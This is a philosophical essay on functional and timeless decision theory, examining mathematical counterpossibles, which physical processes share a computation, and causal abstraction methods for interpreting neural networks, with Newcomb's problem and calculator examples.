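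Program explanation suits the calculators well. Any working machine that multiplies 678 by 987 will show 669186, whatever its individual electrons do. A defender of purely physical nodes can accept this as an explanation of why the screens agree. If the water that cracked the flask had been cooler, the flask would probably have survived, but the product of two numbers could not have been different, so a program explanation doesn't tell us what would have happened if it had been.

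### If 13 had not been prime

Baron and colleagues try to make sense of that kind of supposition. They use the same three stages as ordinary counterfactual reasoning: choosing what to hold fixed, changing the fact in question, and following the change through everything else. For instance, to ask whether the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, we might hold the past fixed, remove the throw and see what happens to the bottle.

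They begin with an objection like the one against putting a product in the graph, which was that if 678 × 987 were 669168, then 18 would equal 0. Their example is that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 12 would be 13, 0 would be 1, and all numbers would be equal. They reply that this reasoning holds too much fixed. Suppose John wore a green jacket to a photo shoot, and we ask what would have happened had he worn a blue one. If we insist that he still wore the green jacket, we can "prove" that blue is green. Nobody reasons like that, because when we imagine him in the blue jacket, we let the green one be somewhere else. Similarly, we can derive 18 = 0 only by assuming that 678 × 987 is still 669186.

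Another worry is that someone who supposes that 17 is not prime is really imagining that the word "seventeen" names a different number. Baron and colleagues answer with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. We can suppose that it is true or that it is false. One of these is impossible, but we don't change the subject when we suppose the impossible one. This reply suits decisions particularly well, since a decider also compares several outputs without knowing which her program can give.

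For the cicadas, the procedure works as follows.

1. Hold fixed the mapping between the natural numbers and the cicadas' life cycles in years, so that any change in how the numbers divide becomes a change in how the years divide.
2. Replace multiplication with a function that gives the same results except that 2 and 6 now yield 13 and not 12. This gives 13 the factors 2 and 6. If a contradiction results, hold less of arithmetic fixed and try again, but keep as much as possible.
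3. Work out the physical consequences. A period of 13 years now divides into six two-year periods or two six-year periods, so 13-year cicadas meet predators with those cycles every time they emerge. The 13-year cycle loses its advantage, and the cicadas would not have evolved it.

To be useful, the procedure must also reject some conditionals. If 12 had the extra factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cycle would be even worse than it is, but cicadas with 13-year cycles would be unaffected. These cicadas would also keep their 13-year cycles if 13 had the factors 19 and 23, since, according to Baron and colleagues, the ecological conditions rule out predators with such long cycles.

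Baron and colleagues then write the explanation as a causal model. Each variable is a statement with the value 1 for true or 0 for false, and each dependent variable takes the lowest value among its parents. The conclusion, that the cicadas evolve cycles of 13 and 17 years, becomes 0 if either "there is a predator with a two-year cycle" or "13 and 17 share no factors with 2 or 3" is set to 0. They emphasise that the method works in exactly the same way whichever of these two statements is mathematical. That doesn't show that changing the mathematical statement makes sense, because the equations only show what follows from a change, as with the kitten and the lizard.

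### How much of arithmetic survives

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that the change to 13 cannot stay small. Write ⊗ for the altered multiplication. It still gives 2 ⊗ 3 = 6, 2 ⊗ 2 = 4 and 4 ⊗ 3 = 12, so there are two ways of multiplying 2, 2 and 3:

- 2 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) = 2 ⊗ 6 = 13
- (2 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 = 4 ⊗ 3 = 12

Kasirzadeh leaves out the brackets and concludes that 12 would equal 13. A defender could avoid the contradiction by accepting that the grouping now matters. But Baron and colleagues promised that the new function would preserve the theorems of arithmetic except where changing the factors of 13 required disruption, and this one loses much more. Different numbers can now share the same set of prime factors, for example, and Kasirzadeh says the intended surgical strike on 13 becomes "a doomsday attack on number theory".

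Baron and colleagues had partly anticipated this. When we suppose that Suzy did not throw her rock, we don't ask what went on in her arm a moment earlier. We remove the contradictions that bear on our question and ignore the rest. However, Kasirzadeh's contradiction uses only a handful of small numbers, including the new factors of 13. She also considers logics that tolerate some contradictions, and points out that this is no reason to think her contradiction is harmless. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* raises a related objection, that the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers because the change alters their structure.

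People seem to understand such conditionals and tell them apart. *Counterpossibles in Science* (McCloone, Grützner and Stuart, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants consistently judged one of two mathematical conditionals true and the other false, and explained their answers by the mathematical relation between the two halves. Whether they thought the "if" clause was possible made no difference to their answers. But people could give such answers by following the connection between two statements, without any idea of how the world would look if the first were true.

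### Which link to hold fixed

The mapping in the first step raises the more serious difficulty for the output node. Baron and colleagues concede that we cannot hold every link between numbers and the world fixed. If the same change in arithmetic turned the inverse-square law of gravity into an inverse-cube law, there would be no galaxies and therefore no cicadas. So they hold fixed only the link to the life cycles. They do not try to justify this choice. They assume that the conditionals about the cicadas have the expected truth values and ask what we must hold fixed to get those values.

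What the calculators would show depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose that multiplication stayed the same except that 678 × 987 was 669168. If we hold fixed that each screen shows the product, both screens show 669168. If we hold the circuits fixed instead, each machine still works out 4,746, 54,240 and 610,200, adds them up and shows 669186. The same choice arises for the insects. A predator that appears every second year, including years 12 and 14, misses a cicada that comes out in year 13 unless the order of the years also changes.

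The counterfactual reading of the arrow is therefore true if we hold fixed the link between the product and the machines, and false if we hold fixed how the machines work. Yudkowsky needs to hold the link fixed, while a defender of physical nodes will hold fixed how the machines work. The procedure supports Yudkowsky's view only because it starts by holding the link fixed, so it can't justify that choice.

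### Dependence that is not causal

Someone might accept the arrow but deny that it represents a cause. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has developed structural equations for grounding, a relation in which one fact holds in virtue of a more basic one. The standard example is Socrates and the set whose only member is him. Neither can exist without the other, but the set exists because Socrates does, not the reverse, so in Schaffer's equations the set's variable takes its value from the variable for Socrates. The equations can also show how a fact depends on its grounds. "Ann and Bob both came" takes the lower of the values of "Ann came" and "Bob came", while "Ann or Bob came" takes the higher.

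Schaffer gives laws of metaphysics the role that laws of nature have in a causal model, and he thinks we need the metaphysical laws even in familiar cases. *The Ground Between the Gaps* (Schaffer 2017) argues that there is an explanatory gap between a water molecule and the two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that make it up, and that a principle of grounding has to bridge it.

The idea applies to part of what happens in a calculator. Two facts, that 678 × 987 is 669186 and that this machine's task is to multiply those numbers, ground a third, that the correct number for this machine to show is 669186. This doesn't require the product to have any physical effect on the machine. But a chooser in Newcomb's problem cares about what is in the box, which depends on what the predictor's simulation actually returned. To infer the actual result from the correct one, she must assume that the simulation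 would still have returned the correct result if that result had been different, so she has to hold the link between the two fixed after all.

Kathrin Koslicki, in *Where Grounding and Causation Part Ways*, argues that structural equations do not transfer smoothly from causation to grounding. In *Grounding is not Causation*, Sara Bernstein opposes the attempt to make grounding less mysterious by describing it as a metaphysical kind of causation. Structural equations also need to be interpreted, so McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, asks what makes an interpreted model suitable for analysing causation.

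*Classifying Dependencies* proposes to distinguish causing from grounding by the status of the principles that connect the two things. By that test, the arrow from the product to the screen is mixed, because arithmetic leads from the two numbers to their product and the physics of circuits leads to the lights on the screen. This may be why people disagree about whether the arrow is causal. Agreeing on a name for it would not settle whether both screens would have been different.

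### What each view needs

Yudkowsky and his successors do not need the influence reading, so it is no objection to them that numbers cause nothing. The bets on the two calculators require only the uncertainty reading, which a defender of physical nodes can also accept as long as the result is not called a causal graph. Timeless and functional decision theory need the counterfactual reading once setting an output differs from learning it, and the term "subjunctive dependence" makes that reading explicit. An inner-state theorist needs real influence, but only between physical events. If no graph is used, an agent who conditions on her own output can rely on uncertainty alone, and one who searches for proofs relies on logical implication.

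Observing the screens could not distinguish the influence reading from the uncertainty reading, since both predict that the screens will agree. The counterfactual reading is the one theorists could make progress on. They would need a rule for when to hold fixed the link between a computation and a machine, and when to hold fixed the machine's workings. The rule would need a basis other than the verdicts they want about cicadas or boxes, and it would have to define the link. Defining the link is fairly easy for a calculator, which engineers built to multiply, but much harder for a predictor who is right 99% of the time and may never have run the chooser's reasoning.

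## Which physical processes share one computation

Applying functional decision theory requires identifying which processes have an arrow from the decider's output node. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) draw an arrow to every process that instantiates, or carries out, the decider's function. If there is no fact about which processes instantiate the function, the theory gives no definite advice, even in Newcomb's problem.

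### Two calculators and a minus sign

The philosopher William MacAskill raises this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't, so it shows −4 for 2 + 2. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so the two run different algorithms. But if foreigners use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

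MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and that we can assign an algorithm to either only by interpreting what it displays. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation, so the chooser should take one box if we interpret the simulation as running her algorithm and both boxes if we don't.

A commenter under the critique replied that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one translation between them preserves every step. A simulation that answers "une boîte" predicts the chooser's decision just as well as one that answers "one box". One of the simulation's two possible answers triggers the mechanism that fills the box, whatever anyone takes that answer to mean.

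The ordinary and foreign machines seem to share one computation. If the ordinary screen shows the sum S and the foreign screen shows −S, a causal graph needs only one node, with an arrow to each screen. Some readers have argued that the foreign machine must work out the ordinary sum first, while others have said that one could equally describe the ordinary machine as dropping the minus sign from the foreign answer. We can draw the graph without settling this, because relabeling the node as −S changes the equations but not how the screens vary with each other.

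*Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) restates MacAskill's objection, and a commenter there applies to shared computation the test that Yudkowsky had proposed for dependence, which is whether supposing an output for one program lets us infer the output of the other. The commenter's example is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between a player in a red room and her twin in a blue room. Her program is in the language C. His is in "c", an invented language in which upper-case and lower-case letters have traded places. She can reason as follows:

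1. Suppose that her program cooperates in her situation. There is then a complete record of the steps by which it does so.
2. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives another valid record, so the program would also cooperate in the blue room against a twin in the red room.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does, so her twin cooperates too.

The same steps show that if she defects, he defects, so she cooperates. The difference in notation has no effect because she can prove that the translation is harmless.

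The inference test can also include too much, as it does with Drescher's digit of pi and with the post's variant of the smoker's story. In that variant, a program checks whether a woman has a certain lesion. If she does, the program damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision to smoke is then evidence about what the program did, although she has no control over what it did. She can infer her twin's choice from their two programs alone, but she can't work out what the checking program did without knowing about the lesion. The test could therefore accept only inferences that are proofs, but that would exclude most realistic predictors, since nobody can prove from the wiring of a person's brain what a good judge of character will predict about her.

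### Rocks and walls

MacAskill has another argument that doesn't depend on notation. On most accounts, a physical process carries out a computation if some mapping pairs the states of the process with the states of the computation, and there are very many mappings. If one of them happens to pair part of the US economy with the chooser's reasoning, then supposing that she decides differently also means supposing that the economy is different.

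Philosophers of mind were already arguing about such mappings in the 1980s. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system carries out every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. His method can make a rock multiply 678 by 987:

| Minute | State of the rock | Paired with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | 678 × 7 = 4,746 |
| 2 | r2 | 678 × 80 = 54,240 |
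| 3 | r3 | 678 × 900 = 610,200 |
| 4 | r4 | total = 669,186 |

The rock's atoms are never in exactly the same arrangement twice, so each minute there is a new state to pair with the next step. John Searle similarly argued that so many molecules are moving in the wall behind him that some pattern of their movements has the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. He concluded that computation is something an observer assigns to an object rather than a physical feature of it.

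David Chalmers argued that a mapping from an object's physical states to the steps of a computation must be right about what the object would have done in other circumstances, as well as what it did. A calculator that shows 669186 for 678 × 987 would have shown 669864 for 678 × 988. A table that pairs a rock's states with the steps of the first multiplication contains nothing about what the rock would have done with other numbers.

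Chalmers also found that this requirement is too weak by itself. Take an abstract machine that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B, and a rock that contains a clock and a dial. We pair the clock's successive ticks with A, B, A and so on when the dial is at 1, and with B, A, B and so on when it is at 2. The mapping now correctly gives what would have happened from either starting state, although the rock only keeps time. Chalmers therefore added that the states of a computation have parts, that each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and that the regions must affect one another as the computation's rules require. In a calculator, the circuit that holds 4,746 is separate from the one that holds 54,240, and a change in either changes the total.

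This rules out the rock and very probably the economy. It also fits what a decision-maker needs from the arrows in the causal graph. Only someone who has already done the multiplication can fill in the last column of Putnam's table, so nobody can learn the product from the rock. If she finds a mistake in her arithmetic, she corrects the table, and the rock doesn't change. An engineer, however, can describe how a calculator's circuits represent numbers without knowing the answer, and then read the answer off the screen.

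Chalmers accepted that one object can carry out many computations at once, and denied only that every object carries out all of them. A commenter who had read a draft of MacAskill's critique called this multiplicity of computations "one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account". He added that he needs facts about computation anyway, because whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on which computation it runs, not on what it is made of. But people who reject computational theories of mind, which were Searle's target, can't use this as a reason to believe in such facts.

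### How finely to describe a computation

In *What Program Are You* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson objected to timeless decision theory on the grounds that a physical object can be divided into a program and its data in many ways. At one extreme, everything runs the same program, the laws of physics, on different data, while at the other, every physical state is a separate program with no data. An agent who asks what else runs her program must therefore choose a division first, and the more detail she includes in the program, the fewer others share it.

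All three of these descriptions fit the calculator in Mongolia:

- It multiplies 678 by 987 by adding three partial products. Machines of the same design share this computation.
- It multiplies 678 by 987. A machine that adds up 987 copies of 678 also shares this one.
- It finds the last digit of 678 × 987. Even a machine that multiplies 8 by 7 does the same, since both results end in 6.

How many screens would change if the result had been different depends on which description we use.

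For a decider, the choice of description can reverse the recommendation. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual defection 1 each. Suppose that she will meet one of 1,000 people at random, and that anyone who doesn't share her computation defects. With some invented numbers for how many share it, she can expect the following:

| Her computation is | Shared by | If she cooperates | If she defects |
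|---|---|---|---|
| everything in her mind | 1 | 0.005 | 1 |
| her reasoning about this dilemma | 150 | 0.75 | 1 |
| weighing payoffs and picking the better option | 600 | 3 | 1 |

*Notes on Can you control the past* (2022) favours something between the extremes. Two exact duplicates would match in everything, including the picture each would draw on a whim, but cooperation in a one-shot dilemma requires only that the players share a decision algorithm, which is "notably smaller than your entire mind". This is sensible because what the decider had for breakfast usually has no effect on whether she cooperates. It suggests that her description of the computation should include exactly the details that affect her output. By that standard, the description in the last row leaves out too much. Two people who both weigh payoffs and pick the better option share an algorithm, but they aren't running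 the same computation if different beliefs lead them to choose differently.

However, her belief about who shares her computation does make a difference. Someone who describes the computation finely expects few others to share it, so she defects, while someone who describes it coarsely expects many and cooperates. Their calculations differ, so neither should count the other. She therefore has to decide how finely to describe her computation before she can count the people who share it, and that decision changes the number.

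The 2026 post adds a puzzle about a decider whose twin is psychologically identical to her up to the moment of the dilemma, and then defects. Since he defects, she should defect too. But then both have run the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, and if she cooperates, they have not run the same algorithm. If she knows what he chose, the puzzle is easy to answer, because she has information he lacked and so runs a different computation. The puzzle is therefore about what she has most reason to do when she doesn't know his choice. A functional decider can reply that if the two run one computation, his defection means that she will defect as well, and supposing that she cooperates means supposing that he does too. She therefore rejects the puzzle's assumption that his choice can stay fixed while hers varies.

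### Uncertainty about the wiring

A modeller who doesn't know which computation a device runs can include that uncertainty in the graph, as Yudkowsky suggested in his correspondence with Drescher. He was inclined to draw error-prone calculators as unreliable copies of a single right answer, but thought a more principled graph might contain physical gates that determine which computation's output reaches each screen.

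Suppose that the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune each have a 5% chance of faulty wiring, independently of each other. A miswired machine swaps the last two digits of 987 and computes 678 × 978, which is 663,084. The graph now needs an output node for each product and a physical switch for each machine:

- If the switch is in its normal position, the screen shows 678 × 987.
- If the wiring is faulty, the screen shows 678 × 978.

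Both machines work properly with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and both are miswired with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. So they agree with probability 0.905, and about 0.3% of those agreements (0.0025 / 0.905) are on the wrong product. Agreement is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that both machines run the intended computation. An observer who supposes a different value for 678 × 987 should expect each screen to change with probability 0.95, because the causal graph has no arrow from that product to a miswired machine.

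The same method works for a predictor. Let r be the probability that the prediction depends on the chooser's output. If it doesn't, let s be the probability that the predictor fills the box anyway. The box is full with probability

- r + (1 − r)s if she takes one box
- (1 − r)s if she takes both

The difference is r, so taking one box is better when r × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, when r exceeds 0.1%. She doesn't need to settle the question of instantiation as long as she gives at least that much probability to there being an arrow.

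The predictor's record may tell her very little about r. MacAskill imagines a predictor who goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Suppose that 1,000 of each have played and that 99% followed the national habit:

| | Took one box | Took both | Opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scots | 990 | 10 | always full |
| English | 10 | 990 | always empty |

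The predictor was right about 99% of the people who took one box and 99% of those who took both, yet r is zero. We can see this by separating the record by the two nationalities. All ten Scots who took both boxes found the million. A predictor who ran their reasoning with 99% accuracy would have withheld the million from almost all of them.

MacAskill points out that most realistic predictors would use some such shortcut. Functional decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason for adopting the theory. He reports that Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, suggested accepting the result. This seems correct for the nationality case. Even an evidential decider who knows she is Scottish takes both boxes, because the opaque box is full for Scots whatever they do.

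Other shortcuts may give a weak connection. In a commenter's example under the critique, a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, which is partly why they take both boxes. If one of them supposes that she takes one box, she may have to suppose that the others who read it do too. That might slightly change the predictor's view of Scots, but perhaps not enough to change what it does with the box.

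MacAskill also objects that the theory's recommendation can change abruptly. He describes a series of cases in which a physical process influences both the choice and the contents of the box. The process starts as a simple common cause and becomes slightly more like an agent making a prediction in each later case. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change must switch the recommendation from two boxes to one. Commenters replied that any rule for picking the best option has such switches. A traveller who always takes the cheaper of two hotels will change hotels when its price rises just above the other's. This reply works if r rises gradually, because the two options are then equally good at the point where the recommendation changes, but it would fail if r jumped from 0 to 1.

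It is also unclear what r measures. In the example of the miswired calculators, r can express ignorance, because a technician could open the case and find out which computation each machine runs. If MacAskill is right that there is no fact about whether a predictor runs the chooser's reasoning, then r would not express ignorance of anything. The commenter on MacAskill's draft replied that for a Bayesian, the probabilities in a decision problem are subjective anyway, though he conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse.

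### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study neural networks have a similar problem when they try to work out which algorithm a trained network is using. Their definitions resemble Chalmers's requirement. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published a general version in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) set out both versions before criticising how researchers use them.

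The definition starts with a low-level system, such as a network of neurons, and a high-level algorithm written as a causal graph. A map translates states of the system into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system if the map covers all of the algorithm's states, and if intervening on the system and then translating its state gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, also requires each variable in the algorithm to have its own separate group of low-level parts.

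An engineer could use this to check whether the calculator in Mongolia really adds three partial products. She runs it on 678 × 987, but partway through she replaces the 4,746 in its circuits with what the same circuit holds during a run on 111 × 987, which is 111 × 7 = 777. If she is right about the algorithm, the screen will show

777 + 54,240 + 610,200 = 665,217

which is the answer to neither multiplication. A machine that looks up products in a stored table has no circuit that would give this result. Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an interchange intervention, and measure how well an algorithm fits by the share of swaps that turn out as it predicts. The test requires no change to arithmetic, since the engineer alters only the machine. MacAskill's foreign calculator can pass with a map that reverses the signs, and Putnam's rock fails because altering its state in the first minute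 has no suitable effect on its state in the fourth.

Neural networks are harder to test because a single quantity may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a further program, an alignment map, to find where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes along which they measure the neurons' activity. The definition itself contains no such restriction. Sutter and colleagues prove that without it, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

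- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof concerns swaps between values that come from actual inputs, as in the engineer's test. Roughly, every layer still contains the whole input, so a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself and then pick a network state that gives the required output. This is close to Putnam's argument about the rock, except that the map now also gets the counterfactual cases right.

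The experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. In one task, a small network received four groups of numbers and had to report whether the first two groups matched if and only if the last two did. With a complicated map, more than 80% of swaps came out as the algorithm predicted even when the network's connections were still random. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Complicated maps achieved a perfect fit with untrained models of every size, while linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

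When Sutter and colleagues tested one of the complicated maps on names that were not in its training data, it fit poorly, so some of the maps' success must have come from memorising the training examples. They also cite earlier work showing that several algorithms can fit the same network, and conclude that nobody has a principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

In Newcomb's problem, a successful mapping is therefore weak evidence that a predictor runs the chooser's reasoning, because someone free to choose any map might find the chooser's algorithm in a device that can't predict anyone. MacAskill's objection is strongest on the choice of maps. There may well be a fact about which computations a process carries out under a given restriction on maps, but a decider also needs a reason to use that restriction.

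### Fixing the maps in advance

Theorists could make progress by choosing a restriction on maps before they know which decisions it will favour. They might allow only simple maps, or only maps that work on inputs nobody used to find them. Under the restriction, the twin written in c and the foreign calculator should share a computation with their counterparts, but the rock, the clock with a dial and the predictor who goes by nationality should not. Theorists would also need a rule for how finely to describe the decider's reasoning that doesn't depend on how many partners she hopes to have.

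The informative cases would then be the unclear ones, such as an old friend who predicts what the chooser will do, or a near copy of her with slightly different beliefs. If several reasonable restrictions on interpretation gave similar values of r for these cases, the remaining freedom would hardly affect what she should do. With the usual sums in the boxes, the values would only need to be on the same side of 0.1%. If they ranged from zero to nearly one, functional decision theory would give definite advice about exact copies and simulations but not about the friend.

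## What it means to suppose that a computation had a different output

Even if theorists agreed about which processes carry out the chooser's computation, she would still have to suppose that her program returns "one box", and then that it returns "both boxes", to compare her options in Newcomb's problem. It can return only one of these, so one of the suppositions is as impossible as 678 × 987 being 669168. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Functional decision theory works only if some counterpossibles are true and others false. "If my program returned 'both boxes', I would get $1,000" doesn't help the chooser when "if my program returned 'both boxes', I would get $1,001,000" is equally true.

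### How a contradiction spreads

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. Let S be a program that outputs 1, for one box, and suppose that it outputs 2, for both:

1. S outputs 2, by supposition.
2. S outputs 1, as anyone can prove by running its code.
3. So S does not output 2, since a program has only one output.
4. By step 1, either S outputs 2 or there is a giraffe in the opaque box, because an "or" sentence needs only one true half.
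5. Step 3 rules out the first half of step 4, so there is a giraffe in the opaque box.

The same steps prove that the box is empty and that it is full. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

Schwarz thinks functional decision theory is doomed if suppositions work this way, and he points out that mathematicians seem to reason like this. To prove there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one and derive a larger prime. They then accept that if there were a largest prime, there would be a prime larger than it.

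Mathematicians are more selective about claims they have not yet settled. In the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky recalls that they believed the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. Nobody would have cared that 2 = 1 also implies the theorem, although that implication is just as valid logically. His example suggests that a decider who has not yet worked out her output can safely suppose either possible output. But it doesn't explain why the implication from the Taniyama conjecture is better than the one from 2 = 1.

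### Trivial truth and impossible worlds

On the standard account of counterfactuals, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have survived" is true if the bottle survives in the possible worlds most like ours where she doesn't throw. A counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is called a counterpossible. Every counterpossible is true on this account, because there are no possible worlds where the "if" clause holds and so none where it holds and the rest of the conditional fails.

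The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this result in *Counterpossibles*. A later version, *Counterpossibles* (2018), compares such conditionals with general statements about things that don't exist. If there are no unicorns, "every unicorn is asleep" and "every unicorn is awake" are both true, however odd that sounds.

Some counterpossibles look false. *Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses Williamson's example of someone who answered "11" when asked for 5 + 7, but wrongly believes that he answered "13". It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got the sum wrong, and false that he would have got it right. Williamson replies that this difference between the two conditionals disappears when we think the case through, because if 5 + 7 were 13, 0 would equal 1, so someone who gave 0 right answers would have given 1.

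Williamson attributes the appearance of falsehood to a mental shortcut. People who accept "if A were so, B would be so" automatically reject "if A were so, B would not be so". This works whenever A is possible. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) credits him with showing philosophers that such shortcuts matter to their methods. People apply them without reflection, so they can make mistakes without noticing.

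If Williamson is right, the formula of timeless decision theory fails. Newcomb's problem has four possible payoffs: $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. An output that S cannot return would lead to each of them with probability 1, so the formula values that output at their sum, $2,002,000. A chooser who was certain whether S outputs 1 or 2 would therefore prefer the other output. Williamson's view still allows taking one box, but the argument for doing so cannot rest on counterpossibles.

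Daniel Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, allows counterpossibles to be false by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which is impossible. On Nolan's approach, "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have made a famous discovery" can be true, because he makes one in the nearest impossible worlds where he succeeds. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, giraffes would have been blue" can be false, because giraffes keep their usual colour in those worlds. Impossible worlds need not obey classical logic, so a contradiction in one of them need not make every statement true there.

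*Against Vacuism* supports the same conclusion. Like Baron and colleagues in their example of John's jacket, it argues that counterpossibles look trivially true only when we hold too much fixed. It finds examples in science and extends them to mathematics. *The counterpossibles of science* defends the orthodox view against such examples, including some from the theory of computation, and argues that scientists can do without false counterpossibles.

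I think Nolan's approach fits how people reason about mathematics better than Williamson's, but it does not settle Newcomb's problem. Two impossible worlds could each be the nearest one where the chooser's program, S, outputs 2. In the first, S outputs 2 wherever it runs, including in the predictor's simulation, so she gets $1,000. In the second, S outputs 2 in her brain but 1 in the simulation, so she gets $1,001,000. The first keeps the rule that a program has one output, but the second changes fewer physical events. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can both accept impossible worlds and disagree about which of these is nearer.

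### What surgery leaves open

Intervening on a graph seems to make this dispute unnecessary. Step 2 of the giraffe derivation uses the code of S. When a modeller sets the output node to 2, she deletes the equation that connects the output to the code, so the derivation can no longer use step 2. She then follows only the arrows out of the node, to the act, the prediction and the box, none of which contradicts the new value.

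This works as long as the output is the only mathematical fact in the graph. Suppose the predictor uses another program, T, which provably returns the same output as S. If T has its own node with no arrow from S, T still outputs 1 after the intervention sets S's output to 2, so the graph contains two equivalent programs with different outputs. Adding an arrow from S to T fixes this. But the modeller cannot draw an arrow to everything that follows from "S outputs 2", because that statement is false, and in classical logic a false statement implies every statement. The modeller therefore has to decide which mathematical facts change with the output and which stay the same before applying Pearl's procedure.

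### A graph of all mathematical facts

Yudkowsky's more ambitious proposal was to settle this with a full graph of which mathematical facts make others true. Drescher asked what the arrows would mean, what would keep them from forming loops, and whether causation between mathematical facts was a coherent idea. He allowed that applying Pearl's methods to someone's probabilities for mathematical claims could produce a graph without loops. But that graph would represent what that person doesn't yet know, so it might change whenever they proved something.

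One participant objected that reversing any statement in such a graph would make every statement true, by the principle of explosion. He added that the change might instead produce a new system of mathematics, and that we would then need to know how that system related to the rest of the world. Another participant, who was familiar with causal graphs, thought that if logical implication were the causal relation, the graph would be "highly cyclic" and, for most interesting theories, infinite. He also could not see a satisfactory way to define an intervention on it.

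The loops are easy to find. "678 × 987 = 669186" implies "669186 ÷ 987 = 678", and the second implies the first. A natural remedy is to draw arrows only from the earlier steps of a calculation to the later ones, but the same number can come from different calculations:

- 4,746 + 54,240 + 610,200 = 669,186
- 678,000 − 8,814 = 669,186

One way to calculate 678 × 987 is to add the three partial products, and another is to subtract 678 × 13 from 678 × 1,000. Neither method seems to be what makes the product 669,186.

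The effects of an intervention also depend on the method of calculation. Suppose someone changes the result of 678 × 987 from 669,186 to 669,168 and asks what happens to 678 × 988. If she calculates the second product by adding 678 to the first, it changes from 669,864 to 669,846. If she calculates it from the partial products 5,424 + 54,240 + 610,200, it remains 669,864. A graph of calculation steps can therefore describe what would happen in a particular program, but not what would be true of the numbers.

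Dependence between decisions can form loops too. Arbital describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two copies of this program play each other, Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof and cooperate. Each copy's cooperation seems to explain the other's. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks this loop is an important part of the case, which a graph without loops would leave out.

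### Schwarz's objections and a contingent alternative

Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that a full statement of the theory needs a "non-trivial" account, meaning one on which not all counterpossibles are true. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. People reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and an agent needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, such as those about how a prediction would vary with her output.

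Schwarz doubts that the gap is so easy to fill. He worries about probabilities as well as explosion. A decider who supposes that S outputs 2 presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that S does not output 2. She would then be certain of both the axioms and a sentence that contradicts them, which no ordinary probability function allows.

His other worry is that the supposition is so general. "Oswald did not shoot Kennedy" concerns one event on one day, whereas a decision theory's output for a problem has no date. Say functional decision theory actually recommends one act in problem P and another in problem P′. If we suppose that it recommends a different act in P, may we hold its recommendation in P′ fixed? If not, the theory could recommend an act in one kind of problem for the sake of benefits in another. The products 678 × 987 and 678 × 988 raised the same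 question.

Schwarz illustrates the danger with a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that they would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's answer were not to have children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So, according to the theory, he should have children. A defender could reply that father and son rarely run the same computation, but that doesn't show that the answer would be right if they did.

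He suggests replacing the impossible supposition with a possible one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Alexander Kocurek, 2024) develops this idea. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can mean a particular function or whichever function the decider uses. "The winning number" is ambiguous in the same way: if the winning number was 12, it could have been 7, although 12 could not have been 7. Similarly, a particular function could not have had a different output, but the decider could have used a different function. If she supposes only that her algorithm, whichever it is, outputs "both boxes", her supposition is possible.

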